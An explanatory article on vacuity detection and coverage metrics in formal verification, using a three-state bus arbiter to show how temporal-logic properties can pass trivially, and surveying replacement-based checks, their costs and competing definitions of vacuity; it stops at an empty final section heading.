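# Vacuity detection and coverage metrics: finding formal specifications that say too little

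## How a property can hold and constrain nothing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually automated, to show that a circuit, a piece of software or a controller behaves as its designers intend. Engineers first write that intention down as *properties*, which are formal statements about how the system should behave over time. The *specification* consists of these properties and the engineers' assumptions about the environment, meaning everything outside the system that feeds it inputs. A proof shows only that the system has the specified properties. If a property is weak or holds for a trivial reason, the proof succeeds, but the system may still be broken.

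Vacuity detection and coverage metrics check for this problem automatically. A vacuity check searches for parts of a property that do not affect whether it holds. A coverage metric measures how much of the system the properties constrain. Researchers developed both in hardware verification in the 1990s and have since applied them to testing and to proofs about ordinary programs.

### Models, traces and properties

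The original setting is model checking, in which a program called a model checker takes a model and a property and works out whether the property is true of the model. The *model* is a finite description of the system. It consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state; transitions, which give the states that can come next; and labels, which list the basic facts true in each state. Every state has at least one transition out of it, so a run never stops. A *trace* is one run, written as the sequence of facts true at each step.

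The model checker explores everything the model can do and reports whether the property holds. If it fails, the tool prints a counterexample, a trace that violates the property. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* contrasts this with testing, where a tester runs the system on some input sequences and hopes they are representative. Accounting for all input sequences takes more computation, because the number of states tends to multiply with each added component.

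A three-state model is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Think of an arbiter that controls access to some shared resource, such as a memory bus:

- s0 is the starting state and has no label. It goes to itself or to s1.
- s1 has the label r, for "request". It goes to s2.
- s2 has the label g, for "grant". It goes to s0.

One trace of this model visits s0, s0, s1, s2, s0 and so on. Another stays in s0 forever because the bus is never requested.

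Engineers state properties of traces in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the usual "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The five time operators needed here are G (always), F (eventually), X (next), U (until) and W (weak until). The table gives an example of each, evaluated at the starting state.

| Formula | Plain reading | In the three-state model |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬(r ∧ g) | At every step from now on, there is no request together with a grant | Holds |
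| F g | There is a grant now or at some later step | Fails: a trace can stay in s0 forever |
| X r | There is a request at the next step | Fails: s0 can follow s0 |
| ¬g U r | A request comes sooner or later, and no grant comes before it | Fails: the request may never come |
| ¬g W r | No grant comes before the first request, and there may be no request at all | Holds |

The last two rows differ only in whether the awaited event has to happen, which is easy to get wrong when writing a property.

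The formulas in the table are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), where a formula holds in a model if it is true on every trace from the starting state. Branching-time logics use the path quantifiers A ("on every path from here") and E ("on some path from here") to specify which traces count. In the arbiter, EF g ("it is possible to reach a grant") holds, but AF g ("a grant is unavoidable") does not. The best-known branching-time logic is computation tree logic (CTL), which requires a path quantifier directly before every temporal operator.

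The property that an arbiter most obviously needs is that it answers requests. Call it P1:

**P1: G(r → F g)**

At every step, if there is a request, there is a grant at that step or later. In CTL, this requirement is AG(r → AF g).

P1 holds in the three-state model. The label r appears only on s1, and the only transition from s1 leads to s2, which is labeled g. A grant therefore follows every request exactly one step later. There is no request at s0 or s2, so there is nothing to check there.

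Deleting the transition from s0 to s1 makes s1 and s2 unreachable, so the only remaining trace is s0 repeated forever. This arbiter never receives or grants a request. P1 still holds, since the implication r → F g is true at every step when r is always false, and the model checker returns the same answer as before.

The opposite property, G(r → G ¬g), which requires that no request ever gets a grant, also holds on the damaged model.

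### Antecedent failure

P1 is an example of *antecedent failure*, in which an implication holds because its "if" part, the antecedent, never becomes true. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Gurfinkel and Chechik trace the term to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994). Beatty and Bryant verified an existing 16-bit microprocessor circuit using little more than a symbolic simulator, a program that runs a circuit on variables instead of fixed bit values.

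Logicians have known about this for much longer, under the name vacuous truth. In classical logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so a false p makes the statement true whatever q is. If a bus has no children on it, "Every child on this bus is wearing a seat belt" and "Every child on this bus has taken off the seat belt" are both true. Functions such as Python's `all` follow the same convention, returning `True` for an empty list.

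P1 needs the convention that an implication is true when its antecedent is false. The G means that the implication has to be true at every step, including the many steps without a request. If a missing request made the implication false, P1 would fail on any arbiter that is ever idle. Even a whole trace without requests is acceptable. The undamaged model has one, and an arbiter should be allowed to stay in s0 indefinitely. There is a problem only when *no* trace of the model contains a request. Antecedent failure therefore depends on both the property and the model, so nobody can find it by reading the property alone.

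Besides a missing transition, an assumption about the environment can also make P1 hold vacuously. In many designs the requests come from outside, so the verification engineer writes assumptions about which inputs can occur. Gurfinkel and Chechik use nearly the same example as P1, with an environment that controls the requests. They point out that if the environment never produces a request, the property is true of *any* system placed in it. A single assumption that is slightly too strong can rule out every request, and P1 would then hold even if the design's grant wire were cut.

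In testing, a property can also pass vacuously because nobody wrote the right test. Suppose a tester runs the undamaged arbiter only on inputs that never lead to a request. All the tests pass P1, although other inputs would lead to one. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity, and use strong vacuity for cases where some part of the property makes no difference on any input. Strong vacuity is a reason to re-examine the system and the specification, while writing more tests may be enough to fix weak vacuity.

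### Why "holds" is the less informative answer

Suppose someone had made a different mistake and added a transition from s1 to itself, so that a request can wait. P1 now fails, and the model checker prints a trace that goes from s0 to s1 and stays in s1 forever. The arbiter may really starve its users, the model may allow a delay that the hardware rules out, or P1 may be too strict for this design. The trace does not show which of these is the cause, but the engineer can step through it and has a good chance of finding the mistake.

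The damaged model described earlier contains an equally bad mistake, but the tool outputs only one word. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification*, describes this as normal: a negative answer comes with a counterexample, but most model checkers give no additional information with a positive answer.

The imbalance arises because P1 is a claim about all traces, which one bad trace can refute but no single good trace can prove. The tool therefore has an obvious trace to show only when P1 fails. A good trace would still be useful to the user. If the tool had to display a run of the damaged arbiter in which a request occurs and a grant follows, it could not, and the user would see the problem.

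Ball and Kupferman describe the early work on this problem as "suspecting a positive answer". The suspicion is reasonable because people write models and properties by hand, and both can contain errors unrelated to the logic of the proof.

In a widely repeated estimate from 1997, researchers at the IBM Haifa Research Laboratory reported that typically 20% of properties pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% summarizes one laboratory's experience and applies to first runs, when models and assumptions are roughest. The claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem is less secure. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that according to other studies, the people doing the verification do not regard every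 vacuity a tool finds as a problem. Even if the true rate were a quarter of IBM's, one property in twenty would pass for the wrong reason, and the model checker's result would not show which one.

### Two questions about a successful proof

Antecedent failure is the simplest case of *vacuity*, which means that a property holds but some part of it has no effect on whether it holds. In the damaged arbiter, that part is F g, and the property would still hold with any formula in its place.

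Part of a property can be irrelevant even without antecedent failure. If we delete the transition from s0 to itself in the original three-state model, the arbiter cycles through s0, s1 and s2 forever, with a request and a grant in every cycle. P1 holds, and its antecedent is true in every cycle. But the stronger property G F g, "there is always another grant to come", also holds, so P1 would hold even without the condition "if there is a request". Whether that matters depends on what the designer wanted, but it does show that this arbiter can never stay idle, which the designer may well not have known.

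The usual way to detect vacuity, which follows from its definition, is to replace part of the property with something harder to satisfy and check whether the property still holds.

Coverage analysis checks whether each part of the *system* is constrained by some property, and so whether the specification is missing something. The term comes from testing, where a line of code or a branch counts as covered if some test executes it. Ball and Kupferman explain that this meaning is of little use in model checking. The model checker may visit every reachable state whatever the property is, so a visit is no evidence that the property depends on that state. Researchers instead borrowed another idea from testing, which is to make a small change to the system and see whether any property fails. *Coverage* in this sense is the share of a system's parts whose change would make some property fail.

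*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) applies the same notion to proofs about programs. A portion of the code is uncovered if the verification would still succeed no matter what replaced it.

The arbiter shows that the two questions are separate. In the undamaged model P1 is not vacuous, since both the request and the grant affect whether it holds. But P1 still holds if we add the label g to s0, which makes the arbiter issue grants that were not requested. A specification consisting of P1 alone therefore does not rule out unrequested grants, and a vacuity check would not reveal this, because nothing is wrong with any part of P1. The specification needs another property, such as ¬g W r from the table, which at least forbids a grant before the first request.

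Conversely, a vacuous property can still cover part of a model. P1 is vacuous in the damaged model, but adding the label r to s0 would create a request that never gets a grant, and P1 would fail. The absence of a request in s0 is therefore covered under the measure just given.

Kupferman argues that vacuity and coverage checks are in many respects the same procedure, because both repeat the verification after deliberately changing an input. A vacuity check changes the specification, while a coverage check changes the system. An algorithm for one can therefore often be adapted to the other.

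It is harder to reach a verdict on coverage than on vacuity. A property has a limited number of parts, so one can check them all, but there is no list of everything a specification should contain. Ball and Kupferman say it is not clear how to check completeness. They also note that a system's designer often writes its specification, so a behaviour missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

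## Detecting vacuity by replacing parts of a formula

Before a tool can look for vacuity, the phrase "has no effect on whether it holds" needs an exact meaning. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, the IBM researchers behind the 20% estimate, gave it one in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), and published a journal version in 2001. Their definition works by substitution. Write φ for a property and ψ for one of its subformulas, meaning any part of φ that is a formula in its own right. Write φ[ψ ← ξ] for the property that results from putting another formula ξ in ψ's place. Then:

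- ψ *affects* φ in a model if there is some ξ for which φ and φ[ψ ← ξ] have different truth values in that model.
- φ is *vacuous* in a model if φ has a subformula that does not affect it.

In these terms, F g does not affect P1 = G(r → F g) in the damaged arbiter. It does affect P1 in the undamaged arbiter, where a grant follows every request, so replacing F g with its negation, G ¬g, makes the formula false.

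One suitable ξ is enough to prove that a subformula matters. Proving that it does not matter is harder, because the definition covers every possible ξ, and there are infinitely many (g, X g, X X g and so on).

### Why one replacement is enough

The solution is to use the subformula's *polarity*. A subformula is positive if making it easier to satisfy makes the whole property easier to satisfy, and negative if it makes the whole property harder to satisfy. In P1, g is positive because extra grants can only make the property easier to satisfy. The request r is negative because every extra request creates another obligation. We can find the polarity by counting the negations that enclose the subformula, with the left side of an implication counting as one. An even number means positive and an odd number means negative. The temporal operators and the path quantifiers A and E don't affect the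 count.

Now suppose that φ holds and ψ is positive. Checking φ[ψ ← false] is then enough to decide whether ψ affects φ. No formula is harder to satisfy than false, so no other replacement for ψ makes φ harder to satisfy. If φ[ψ ← false] holds, then φ[ψ ← ξ] holds for every ξ, and ψ does not affect φ. If it fails, replacing ψ with false has changed the truth value, so ψ does affect φ. When ψ is negative, the same argument works with true, because replacing ψ with the easiest formula to satisfy makes φ hardest to satisfy.

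This argument requires each subformula to have a single polarity. It fails for an exclusive-or ("r or g but not both"), because making r true more often can make the exclusive-or true at one step and false at another. A similar problem arises when the same subformula appears twice in a property with opposite polarities. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) and other papers handle this case with different definitions of vacuity. The method here treats each occurrence separately.

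It is also enough to test the smallest subformulas, which are basic facts such as r and g. These are called *leaves* because they sit at the ends of the branches when the formula is drawn as a tree. If F g does not affect P1, the g inside it cannot affect P1 either, because changing g is one way of changing F g. In general, if a larger part of a property is irrelevant, the leaves inside it are irrelevant too, so testing the leaves catches every case.

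The complete procedure is short:

1. Check the property on the model. If it fails, print the counterexample and stop.
2. For each leaf, write a strengthened property in which false replaces the leaf if it is positive, and true replaces it if it is negative.
3. Check each strengthened property on the same model.
4. If a strengthened property holds, report that the original is vacuous and name the leaf. If it fails, keep the counterexample.

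A property with n leaves needs up to n extra runs of the model checker. Most properties are short, and the constants usually make the strengthened versions simpler than the original. But a single run on a large design can be slow, and the early methods differ mainly in how many of these runs they perform.

### The arbiter again

P1 has two leaves, r and g. Replacing g by false gives G(r → F false), which simplifies to G ¬r, "there is never a request", because F false is never true. Replacing r by true gives G(true → F g), which simplifies to G F g, "there is always another grant to come". The table shows the results for the three versions of the arbiter.

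| Model | P1 | G ¬r | G F g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three states | Holds | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |
| Transition from s0 to s1 deleted, so no requests | Holds | Holds | Fails | The grant does not affect P1 |
| Transition from s0 to itself deleted, so no idling | Holds | Fails | Holds | The request does not affect P1 |

In the second model, r still affects P1, because P1 would fail without the condition "if there is a request".

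The failed checks are useful too. When G ¬r fails on the original arbiter, the model checker prints a counterexample as it would for any other failure. Say the trace goes through s0, s1 and s2 and then stays in s0. A trace can only violate G ¬r by containing a request. The tool has already proved that P1 holds on every trace, so this one must also contain a grant at or after the request. The counterexample to the strengthened property is therefore a demonstration of the original one, and Beer and colleagues call it an *interesting witness*. (A tool may stop printing at s1, as soon as it has found the request, but any continuation of the trace will do.)

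This gives the engineer a good trace, which a plain "holds" result does not include. The trace above happens to refute G F g as well, because no grant comes after the arbiter settles in s0. It therefore shows that both leaves matter. A longer property may need a separate trace for each leaf.

### Trivial passes when requests do occur

A simple way to look for antecedent failure is to check whether r can ever be true. The replacement method covers this case and others that this check would miss.

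Suppose the bus also has a data signal d, and the specification includes G(r → X(g → X d)), which means that if a grant comes one step after a request, data follows one step after the grant. Suppose a new version of the arbiter always takes two steps to answer. Requests still arrive and get grants, but no grant ever comes one step after a request, so the formula holds whatever the value of d. Replacing d by false reveals this vacuity, because the result, G(r → X ¬g), means that no grant comes one step after a request, and it holds in the new version.

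Beer and colleagues also considered until properties whose left side is never checked. Suppose the arbiter should raise a wait signal w from each request until the grant: G(r → (w U g)). In an arbiter that grants every request in the same step, g is already true at the request, so the property holds even if the wait wire is broken. Replacing w with false gives the stronger property G(r → g), which requires g to be true immediately and also holds in this arbiter. In an arbiter that needs one step to answer, G(r → g) fails, and the counterexample is a trace in which the requester has to wait.

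### IBM's single replacement

Beer and colleagues avoided testing every leaf by working with w-ACTL, a subset of ACTL. ACTL is the part of CTL in which every path quantifier is A once negations apply only to basic facts. In a w-ACTL property, roughly, at least one side of each two-sided operator contains no time operators. Purandare and Somenzi (2002) explain in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that this allows the tool to designate at most one side of each operator as the interesting one and follow those sides down to a single smallest interesting subformula, which in P1 is g. The tool replaces only this subformula, so a vacuity check needs one extra run.

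The extra run often takes very little computation. All the time operators enclose the part that the tool replaces, so putting false there tends to collapse most of the formula, just as P1 collapses to G ¬r. However, the tool never tests the other side, so it would find the arbiter that receives no requests but miss the one that cannot idle.

The IBM estimate that 20% of properties pass vacuously in first runs comes from experience with this restricted check. Beer and colleagues also reported that examining the interesting witness revealed a problem for about 10% of the properties that passed non-vacuously. Out of 100 properties, then, 20 would be vacuous, and examining the witnesses would reveal a problem in up to eight more cases.

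In the witness trace s0, s1, s2, the request is present for one step and gone by the time the grant arrives. If the bus protocol requires a requester to hold its request until the grant, something is wrong, and an engineer who sees the trace may notice. P1 holds and is not vacuous, but it does not mention how long requests last.

Both percentages are practitioners' figures, not results from a controlled study. No comparison group of engineers examined the same designs without witnesses, and any careful review might have found some of the problems behind the 10%. The figures are still good evidence that the check was worth running at IBM, where engineers used it on real hardware and it added little overhead.

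### Checking every subformula

In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003, first presented in 1999), Kupferman and Vardi removed both restrictions. Their method checks whether all subformulas affect the property, and it works for CTL*, a logic that allows path quantifiers and time operators to be combined freely and can express everything that LTL or CTL can.

The wider logic matters because many useful properties are about what is possible. An example is AG(r → EF g), which means that after any request, it is possible to reach a grant. The E puts this formula outside ACTL, so the 1997 method does not apply. Replacing r by true gives AG EF g, which holds in the original arbiter because a grant is reachable from all three states. The property is therefore vacuous in a model where P1 is not. Here the engineer learns that a stronger and simpler property is true, and the vacuity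 does not point to a bug.

Kupferman and Vardi also combined the separate checks into one *witness formula*, which holds exactly when the original property holds non-vacuously. It joins the property to the negation of each strengthened version. For P1 written in CTL, the result simplifies to:

AG(r → AF g) ∧ EF r ∧ EF EG ¬g

In words, every request leads to a grant, a request can occur, and the arbiter can reach a state from which it may go on forever without another grant. The formula contains roughly one copy of the property for each subformula under test, so its length grows with the square of the property's length. (Purandare and Somenzi use "witness formula" for each strengthened version on its own. In their usage, a witness formula that passes is bad news.)

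Interesting witnesses are more complicated for branching-time properties. AG EF g fails if the arbiter can reach a state from which no path leads to a grant, but a single trace cannot show that every path from that state lacks a grant. Kupferman and Vardi therefore studied how to generate single-trace witnesses and counterexamples for these properties.

### What a thorough check costs and finds

Kupferman and Vardi's version was more thorough, but they had not tested whether the additional checks were practical to run or whether engineers would learn anything useful from them. To find out, Purandare and Somenzi extended VIS, an academic model checker, in 2002 to check every leaf of a CTL property, and ran it on 588 properties of 88 models.

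Purandare and Somenzi reduce the computation by checking the original property and all its strengthened versions in a single pass, instead of one after another. A CTL model checker of this kind works from the leaves of the formula up, computing the set of states in which each subformula is true. For some operators it has to repeat a calculation until the set stops changing. Polarity also reduces the work. For a subformula under an even number of negations, the set for a strengthened version always lies inside the original's set, and under an odd number it always contains the original's set. The tool can therefore use a set it has already computed as the starting point for the next one. When two replacements produce identical sets, the tool continues with only one of them.

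In the worst case, the work still grows with the square of the formula's length. In the experiments, a thorough check usually took about as long as plain model checking, and much less time than checking the strengthened versions one by one. Occasionally it was faster than plain model checking. This can happen because a strengthened property implies the original, so once the tool has established that the strengthened one is true in every starting state, it can skip the calculation for the original.

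Of the 588 properties, 470 passed, and the tool derived 2,880 strengthened versions from them. Of these, 547 also passed, or 19%. For comparison, Purandare and Somenzi ran the 1997 method on the properties to which it applied:

| | 1997 method | Every leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Properties the method can handle | 411 | 588 |
| Properties that passed vacuously | 34 | 100 |
| Models with at least one vacuous pass | 8 | 35 |

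The 100 vacuous properties are 21% of those that passed, but this does not confirm IBM's figure of 20%. IBM's figure came from a single replacement per property on new designs, and the same method found vacuity in only 6% of the properties here. The results also varied widely between models, with five accounting for 335 of the 547 passing replacements and 53 having none.

A count of vacuous passes does not show how many mattered. Purandare and Somenzi say that most led to better verification, but they support this with case studies rather than a count of errors. Their strongest case is a floating-point multiplier that came with VIS. Several of its properties have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q), because the multiplier needs three clock cycles to finish. The 1997 method replaces q by false, which reduces the property to "p never happens". Since p happens in the first cycle, the method reports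 no vacuity.

Testing every leaf gave very different results. One property required that if the multiplier starts on valid inputs, its output is valid, where "valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the circuit does not support. Of the 24 possible replacements in this property, 20 passed. When Purandare and Somenzi examined them, they found that the model's environment never assigned a value to the multiplier's start input, and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was always valid, so the property did not need its "if" part. They found the overflow only because the tool had tested individual bits, and the unnecessary "if" part only because it had tested the left side of the implication.

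In another circuit, the thorough check found no errors but did find a better property. The circuit keeps the minimum and maximum of a stream of numbers, and on reset it sets the minimum to the largest possible value and the maximum to zero. The passing replacements showed that the top bit of each register is enough to identify the reset state, which nobody had included in the specification.

The check also reported some vacuous passes that did not point to a useful change. In a model of the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which neighbours at a table share chopsticks, one property forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick. The property puts each philosopher in one of four states, which the model stores as two bits, one for each chopstick. The tool reported vacuous passes because the property is equivalent to a shorter formula about two of the bits. Using the shorter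 formula would not have improved the verification. Purandare and Somenzi considered such reports acceptable given the check's other discoveries.

With overhead this low, there is little reason to leave the check out. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) argue in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* that it should accompany every model-checking run. They consider it essential when a CTL model checker produces no trace to inspect, which happens when a universal property holds, when an existential property fails, and whenever a property mixes universal and existential quantifiers.

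Failures can also be vacuous. Purandare (2005), in the VIS source file *mcVacuum.c*, extends the thorough check to failing properties by reversing the replacements, so that each one makes the property easier to satisfy. If the weaker property still fails, the failure does not depend on the replaced leaf. For example, AF(r ∧ g), "a request and a grant eventually occur together", fails in the original arbiter. AF g and AF r also fail, because the arbiter can stay in s0 forever, so an engineer could not make the property hold by changing the timing between the two signals.

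## Rival definitions of vacuity

The replacement test relies on each subformula having a single polarity. It can give the wrong answer for G(p → p), "at every step, if p then p", where p occurs with both polarities. This property is true of every system, so p has no effect on whether it holds. Suppose p is true at some steps and false at others, and a tool tests the two occurrences separately. It replaces the first occurrence, which is negative, with true and gets G p, which fails. It replaces the second, which is positive, with false and gets G ¬p, which also fails. The tool therefore reports that both occurrences matter. Replacing both with the same formula ξ would have given G(ξ → ξ), which holds for any ξ.

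A subformula that occurs both positively and negatively has *mixed polarity*. Armoni and colleagues addressed mixed polarity while adding vacuity detection to ForSpec, a property language used at Intel. ForSpec has an exclusive-or operator, and a subformula under it has no fixed polarity even if it occurs only once.

### Occurrences and whole subformulas

A tool that always replaces all occurrences together, as G(p → p) might suggest, would miss other cases. *Regular Vacuity* (Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues, 2005) mentions G(ψ → θ) ∧ F ψ as a form that engineers commonly write. For the arbiter, this could be G(r → F g) ∧ F r, where F r requires every trace to contain a request.

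This property holds in the arbiter that cannot idle. Replacing only the first r with true gives G F g ∧ F r, which also holds, so the condition "if there is a request" is unnecessary. Replacing both occurrences with false makes the property fail, because F r becomes F false. The property therefore depends on r as a whole, so a tool that only replaced all occurrences together would not report the unnecessary condition.

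Armoni and colleagues found a vacuous pass of this kind in an Intel design. The property concerned an event built from several signals, and a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed one of them at false. Checking single occurrences revealed this, but checking whole subformulas did not. The researchers recommend running both checks and letting the user decide which reports to ignore.

They also recommend testing larger subformulas as well as the leaves, because the reports are easier to understand. In the Intel design, replacing a leaf inside the event produced a long formula that was hard to interpret, while replacing the whole event produced a short one that made it easy to see what was wrong.

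### What can take the subformula's place

When a subformula occurs with mixed polarity, no single constant makes the property hardest to satisfy, and trying both true and false is not enough. For example, G(p → X p) means "once p is true, it stays true". It holds if we replace p throughout with either constant. But p matters, because a signal that goes on and then off violates the property. A useful test therefore has to include replacements whose value changes over time.

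The definitions disagree about which replacements to include. Suppose φ holds in a model M, and let φ[ψ ← ξ] now mean that ξ replaces *every* occurrence of ψ. Armoni and colleagues compare three definitions of "ψ does not affect φ":

- **Syntactic vacuity:** φ[ψ ← ξ] holds in M for every formula ξ of the logic. This is the 1997 definition applied to all occurrences at once.
- **Structure vacuity:** φ[ψ ← x] holds in M for every set of states in which the new proposition x could be true.
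- **Trace vacuity:** φ[ψ ← x] holds on every trace of M for every set of *steps* at which x could be true.

Structure vacuity and trace vacuity can both be written ∀x φ[ψ ← x], which means "for every x, the property φ holds with x in place of ψ". Under structure vacuity, x must have the same value each time a trace visits the same state, while under trace vacuity its value can change between visits.

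A model with one state, which is labeled p and has a transition to itself, shows the difference. Since p is always true, G(p → X p) holds. Under structure vacuity, the x that replaces p is either always true or always false, and the property holds in both cases. Under syntactic vacuity, an LTL formula ξ replaces p, and every such formula has a constant value here because the future is the same from every step. Both definitions therefore classify the property as vacuous in p. Trace vacuity allows x to be true at the first step and false at the second, which violates the property, so p affects the property under this definition.

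### The argument from robustness

Armoni and colleagues defend trace vacuity by arguing that a verdict should not depend on details irrelevant to the property. Suppose we add to the one-state model a status light q that can change freely at each step. The model now has two states, both labeled p, and each has transitions to both. Neither p nor the property has changed. However, we can now choose ξ = q, and G(q → X q) fails, so the syntactic verdict switches from vacuous to not vacuous. The structure verdict also switches, because x can now be true in one state and false in the other. The trace verdict stays the same, because x could already follow any pattern.

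The syntactic verdict can also depend on the choice of logic. For example, suppose a model starts in a state labeled p and moves to a state labeled q, where it stays forever. The property X q → X X q means that if q is true at the next step, it is also true at the step after that. The property holds in this model, and it still holds when q is replaced with any LTL formula, because the future looks the same from both of those steps. It is therefore vacuous in q. If the logic also has an operator for "at the previous step", the formula "p was true at the previous step" is true at the next step but not at the one after. Replacing q with this formula makes the property fail, so the property is no longer vacuous in q.

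The problem in these small examples can also occur in practice, because model checkers routinely simplify a model before checking it. One standard simplification, cone-of-influence reduction, removes the parts of a model that cannot influence the property, such as the status light. With syntactic or structure vacuity, the verdict could depend on whether the tool performed this reduction first.

A warning is arguably justified in the one-state model, where nothing ever changes and "once p is true, it stays true" is therefore trivial. Trace vacuity misses this because it considers patterns that the model could never produce. The check on single occurrences catches it, because replacing the first p with true gives G X p, which holds. A tool that runs both checks therefore still warns the engineer.

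### Checking trace vacuity with a free variable

Trace vacuity might seem harder to check than the alternatives, since x can follow infinitely many patterns. In fact, an ordinary LTL model checker can consider them all in one run:

1. Split each state of the model into two copies, one with x true and one with x false. Wherever the original had a transition, allow transitions between all the corresponding copies. Traces can begin in either copy of the starting state.
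2. Replace every occurrence of ψ in the property with x.
3. Check the new property on the new model. If it holds, ψ does not affect the original property. If it fails, the counterexample includes a pattern of x that breaks the property.

This works because the model checker already considers every trace, and each trace of the new model is a trace of the old one combined with some sequence of values for x. For G(p → p), the model checker checks G(x → x), which holds. For G(p → X p), it checks G(x → X x), which fails on any trace where x is true at one step and false at the next.

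The time needed grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula, as in ordinary LTL model checking. The new model has twice as many states, but a symbolic model checker, which stores the transitions as a formula instead of listing them, needs only one extra variable.

Structure vacuity is much harder to check. Armoni and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-complete in the size of the *model*, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. LTL model checking is also exponential, but in the length of the formula, which is tiny compared with the model. For syntactic vacuity with mixed polarity, they found neither an efficient algorithm nor a proof that none exists.

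A check that takes as much computation as model checking can still be slow when a tool has to run it for every subformula and occurrence. Armoni and colleagues timed vacuity checking on seven properties from processor designs. For the six where it finished, it took between 1.1 and 26 times as long as checking the property itself. The check on the seventh, which needed 129 replacements, ran out of time. Purandare and Somenzi had more favourable results on CTL.

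One remedy is to check the replacements with a *bounded model checker*, which looks for counterexamples up to a fixed length. It is therefore good at showing that a formula fails, which is the result one hopes for with the replacements. In the case with the ratio of 26, the ordinary model checker needed about four and a half hours for four replacements, while a bounded model checker refuted all four in 25 seconds.

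### Branching time and equivalent models

Trace vacuity is robust for LTL, but Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that it is not robust for branching-time logics. They consider the CTL property AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p), which says that at every reachable state, either all possible next states satisfy p or none do. To apply trace vacuity to this property, we unroll the model into a tree of all its possible runs and let x take either truth value at each node.

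For the one-state model, the tree is a single line in which each point has one successor. So x is either true at all of a point's successors or false at all of them, and the property is vacuous in p. Suppose the state is split into two copies, both labeled p, with transitions from each copy to both copies. p is still always true, but x can now be true at one successor and false at the other, so the property is no longer vacuous in p.

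These two models are *bisimilar*. This means that we can pair up their states, including the starting states, so that paired states have the same labels and every transition from one has a matching transition from the other that leads to another pair. No CTL* formula can distinguish bisimilar models. Gurfinkel and Chechik build this equivalence into their definition:

- **Bisimulation vacuity:** ψ does not affect φ in M if structure vacuity gives that verdict in M and in every model bisimilar to M.

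Equivalent models receive the same verdict by construction. Adding an unrelated component doesn't change the verdict, because the enlarged model is bisimilar to the original with respect to the original propositions. The definition still covers obvious cases of vacuity, such as EX p ∨ AX ¬p, which is true in every model and therefore vacuous in p.

The drawback of bisimulation vacuity is its computational complexity. Deciding it is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the worst case takes exponential time, while CTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For CTL* it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes doubly exponential time. The difficulty already appears with a one-state model that has no label other than p and a formula that mentions only p. Replacing p with x removes the only constraint, and the bisimilar models then include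 every possible way for x to behave. Checking whether the formula is vacuous therefore means checking whether it is true in every model, which is much harder than checking whether it is true in one.

The free-variable method also works for properties that hold and use only the path quantifier A, including all LTL properties. If such a property fails in any bisimilar model, it also fails in the model with a free x, because that model contains every behaviour of x that the bisimilar model could have. The method still works for a property that contains E if ψ occurs only under A.

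Replacing ψ with a free x does not work when ψ is under E. For example, EF g holds in the arbiter, and replacing g gives EF x, which also holds because x *can* become true. The method would therefore report that g makes no difference. But g does matter, because EF x fails in the bisimilar model where x is always false.

Bisimulation vacuity always agrees with trace vacuity on LTL properties, so it extends the older definition. If a property that uses only A is vacuous under this definition in a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the real system, it is also vacuous in the real system. The reverse is not true, because a simplified arbiter might include a request that the real one never receives, which would hide the vacuity of P1.

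### Regular expressions

Hardware engineers often describe sequences of events with regular expressions. In ForSpec, for instance, "e triggers θ" means that θ holds after every stretch of the trace that matches the expression e, and "e seq θ" means that θ holds after at least one such stretch. Consider the property

G((req · true · true) triggers ack)

which requires an acknowledgment three cycles after every request. A design that keeps ack on at all times satisfies it without paying attention to requests. To detect this, a tool needs to replace the whole expression req · true · true and see whether the property still holds.

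A regular expression matches intervals, each with a start and an end, so it can't suitably be replaced with an ordinary proposition, which is true at individual steps. Bustan and colleagues instead replace the expression with a variable y that stands for an arbitrary set of intervals. If the property holds for every such set, the expression does not affect it. *Regular vacuity* means that the property contains such an expression.

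Sometimes a vacuity check must test only part of an expression. In G((req · (¬ack)\* · ack) triggers grant), the expression matches a request followed by zero or more steps without an acknowledgment and then an acknowledgment. A design might turn the grant on immediately after the request and leave it on, whether or not an acknowledgment comes. Replacing only (¬ack)\* · ack reveals this, but replacing the whole expression does not, because the new intervals could end before any request, when there is no grant.

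The free-variable method does not extend to intervals, because the tool must track which intervals have begun but not ended. Many logics that quantify over sets of pairs are undecidable, so it was not obvious that an algorithm existed. Bustan and colleagues found one, but it can need exponential memory (EXPSPACE). They also proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so an exponential overhead is probably unavoidable. Model checking the same logic needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE).

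Most properties do not need this much computation. An expression that occurs only before "triggers" or only before "seq" has a single polarity. The tool can replace it with true\*, which matches every interval, in the first case and with false in the second. Both checks are in PSPACE. Bustan and colleagues examined industrial examples and found that few used the same expression before both operators. One exception described a repeating clock pattern.

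For the remaining cases, Bustan and colleagues propose two definitions that are easier to check. One allows only replacements of the same length as the original expression, and the other replaces each Boolean condition inside the expression separately. Both bring the problem back into PSPACE, but they classify more properties as vacuous. For example, suppose θ is false for the first three steps of each trace and true ever after, and the property "a · b · c triggers θ" holds for that reason. With intervals of exactly three steps, the property holds whatever a, b and c are, so it counts as vacuous. The general definition also allows shorter intervals, which would make the property fail. Bustan and colleagues warn that giving users too many vacuity reports may be counterproductive, and they leave the usability of these definitions to be judged through further industrial experience.

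### Several subformulas at once

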